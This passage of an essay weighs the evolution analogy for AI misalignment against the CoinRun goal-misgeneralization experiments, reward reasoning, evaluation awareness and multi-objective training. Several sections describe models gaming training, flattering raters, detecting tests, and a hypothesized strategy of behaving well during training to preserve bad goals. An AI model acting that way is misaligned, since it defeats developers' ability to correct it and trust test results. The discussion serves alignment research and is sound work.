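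One commenter doubted that the book distinguishes a single training run from the whole process of development, and Gillen couldn't recall a passage that discusses the difference. But if Gillen's reading is right, the two hardly disagree about evolution. Both think the human case shows that the link is unreliable, but not how hard it would be to repair. That difficulty depends on how well developers' methods work, which can't be determined from facts about condoms.

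In *Max Harms's Shortform*, MIRI alignment researcher Max Harms agrees with MacAskill that the analogy has limited value and that developers' ability to plan ahead is an important difference. Harms is more pessimistic than MacAskill about how competently developers will use that ability. In a reply to another review of the book, Harms gives an example of a situation that is hard to prepare for, in which someone copies a human mind into a computer and the copy alters itself until all it wants is to earn money as an accountant. Harms says practically none of a language model's training concerns how to treat such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for condoms.

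A commenter under Gillen's reply adds that developers can't test some situations even if they foresee them. For example, you couldn't find out what a man would do as emperor of the galaxy by telling him he was emperor, because he wouldn't believe you.

### Two gaps

The objective that developers write may not capture what they intend, which AI researchers call outer misalignment. The model may also learn to pursue something other than the written objective, which researchers call inner misalignment.

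Harms blames the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o on training that rewarded human approval. The objective differed from the intention, because people approve of flattery as well as good advice. Harms adds that if slaveholders had rated a model's answers, the model would have learned to argue for slavery. The insects that ate larvae are a similar case if the breeders wanted restraint, because they selected for low numbers.

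Harms quotes an example of the other gap from the book's online supplement. Developers train an AI to paint a barn red, but it might end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner rather than wanting a red barn. Any of these likings would get the barn painted during training.

Writing a training objective exactly doesn't ensure that it measures what the designers want, or determine which motives the trained system acquires. A program can calculate approval to ten decimal places when the designers wanted honesty. Similarly, if a painter is trained to paint barns red, scoring every barn correctly doesn't affect which of several motives he acquires, as long as they all produce red barns.

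Evolution had no intentions, so humans can be evidence only about the second gap, between the training objective and the goals that training produces. Biologists disagree about what fitness is, which makes it hard to say what objective people have departed from. Experiments on AI avoid this difficulty because the researchers wrote the reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged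 obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Here the written reward was what the researchers intended, so only the second gap can explain the failure. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score in every training level. An observer who began with even odds on which goal the agent would learn would still have even odds after 100,000 such levels, because the agent would take the same path under either goal. Only levels with the coin somewhere else could change those odds. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it.

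*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022) reports a second team's repeat of the experiment. When coins could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find them anywhere in the level.

A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that a score can be misleading. A crude program that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, picked up the coin 55.5% of the time. The trained agent did so about 59% of the time, and its small lead may have come from avoiding lava and monsters. Someone who saw only the 59% might have concluded that the agent usually wanted the coin. Cannell's argument from the size of the human population has the same weakness.

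Another game from Langosco and colleagues is closer to the human taste for sugar. The agent earned points by opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The researchers compare such results with human evolution. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a substitute for it. A limited learner can therefore do best with a substitute goal, which becomes a problem only when conditions change.

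Although the CoinRun agent was trained on a single exact reward, it isn't even clear that the agent had one goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the part that chose actions and the part that predicted future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

These agents were tiny, and the researchers had deliberately made the training levels ambiguous. The results show that the second gap exists, but they are weak evidence of how wide it will be in a system that understands far more. They also give the optimists a remedy, more varied training, but this was easy to apply because the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem.

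### Models that can reason about their training

Quintin Pope argues that humans didn't evolve to want inclusive fitness because our ancestors had no concept of it. That explanation doesn't apply to a language model, which can define inclusive fitness and describe what its developers want from it. Training could attach a model's motives directly to ideas of honesty and helpfulness that it has already learned from text. But a model that understands training could also aim at the reward itself, or try to influence how training changes it.

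*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that reasoned explicitly about reward before it had received any alignment training, the stage meant to make a model's behaviour safe. The post concludes that a model from roughly late 2024 could have discovered ways to game its training before that stage began more easily than expected. If so, alignment training starts with a model that already has its own habits.

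Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) point out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. This weakens one of the advantages on MacAskill's list, because watching a model in a thousand situations is less informative if it can tell that they are tests.

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might change later models. For example, it considered that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely. They noticed this while reading transcripts of standard tests at Apollo Research, a safety organization. Nobody had prompted the reasoning, and the test environments didn't mention training. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew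 out of elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning.

In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could reason in the same way, behave well throughout training so that training doesn't change those goals, and act on them afterwards. The transcripts show that a model can think of the necessary first step unprompted, but not that any model has carried out the whole strategy.

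This problem never arose under natural selection, because no ancestral human knew how selection worked or tried to steer it. Dog breeders would face it if their dogs understood which behaviour got them bred and kept it up only until the breeder stopped choosing. On this point the comparison with evolution may be too optimistic, although critics usually call it too pessimistic.

### Several objectives at once

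Developers train a current model on several objectives, often in stages, so the written objective is less simple than it first appeared. Harms says that most of the computing power goes to three kinds of training. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback rewards answers that another model judges to be good. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as sums. Human ratings account for a smaller share.

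Each kind of training has an exact formula, but they all adjust the same weights, and no formula specifies what the finished model was supposed to maximize. Suppose one stage rewards code that passes its tests and another rewards honest reports. A model can satisfy both when the task is possible. When the task is impossible, the first stage would have rewarded rigging the tests and the second would have rewarded admitting failure. What the model does then may depend on how much of each kind of training it had, in what order, and what it learned from each.

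Sotala's constant criterion therefore describes a single stage of training better than it describes the whole process. What a current model was trained to maximize may be a list of things, much as it may be for humans, but developers can look up every item on the model's list. Doulcier and colleagues recommended describing long stretches of evolution as a linked series of shorter ones, and developers have the records to do that for a model. They can ask whether the coding stage made the model less honest without first agreeing on one overall measure for all of its training.

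### How much weight an analogy deserves now

Researchers have begun to measure such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for working out which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Population geneticists ask much the same question about alleles, and the Price equation illustrates the form an answer can take.

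Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, and raters give those answers an average score of 0.7 and the others 0.5. In a simple kind of training, the model learns to imitate its own answers in proportion to their scores. The average score is 0.54 and the covariance between flattery and score is 0.032, so the share of flattering answers rises by 0.032 / 0.54, or about 6 percentage points, to 26%. The calculation doesn't require a view about the model's goals or what training as a whole maximizes. It also suggests that developers could reduce flattery by changing how raters score it.

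Yudkowsky gave the human case great weight because there was no other. In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia complains of having heard the same comparison for 15 years and asks for evidence about AI instead. A good deal of that evidence now exists, and where it does, it should count for much more than the analogy. Researchers can change 2% of an agent's training levels and train it again, but they can't rerun human evolution with contraception in 2% of ancestral environments.

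The analogy is most useful for situations that nobody can safely test, such as an AI with enough power to overrule its developers. Humans are a real case of a species whose options expanded enormously after selection had shaped its motives, but they are only one case, produced by a process that could not look ahead. The more basic point is that a system can learn to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. CoinRun is now a better example of this than contraception, because nobody disputes what the reward was in CoinRun.
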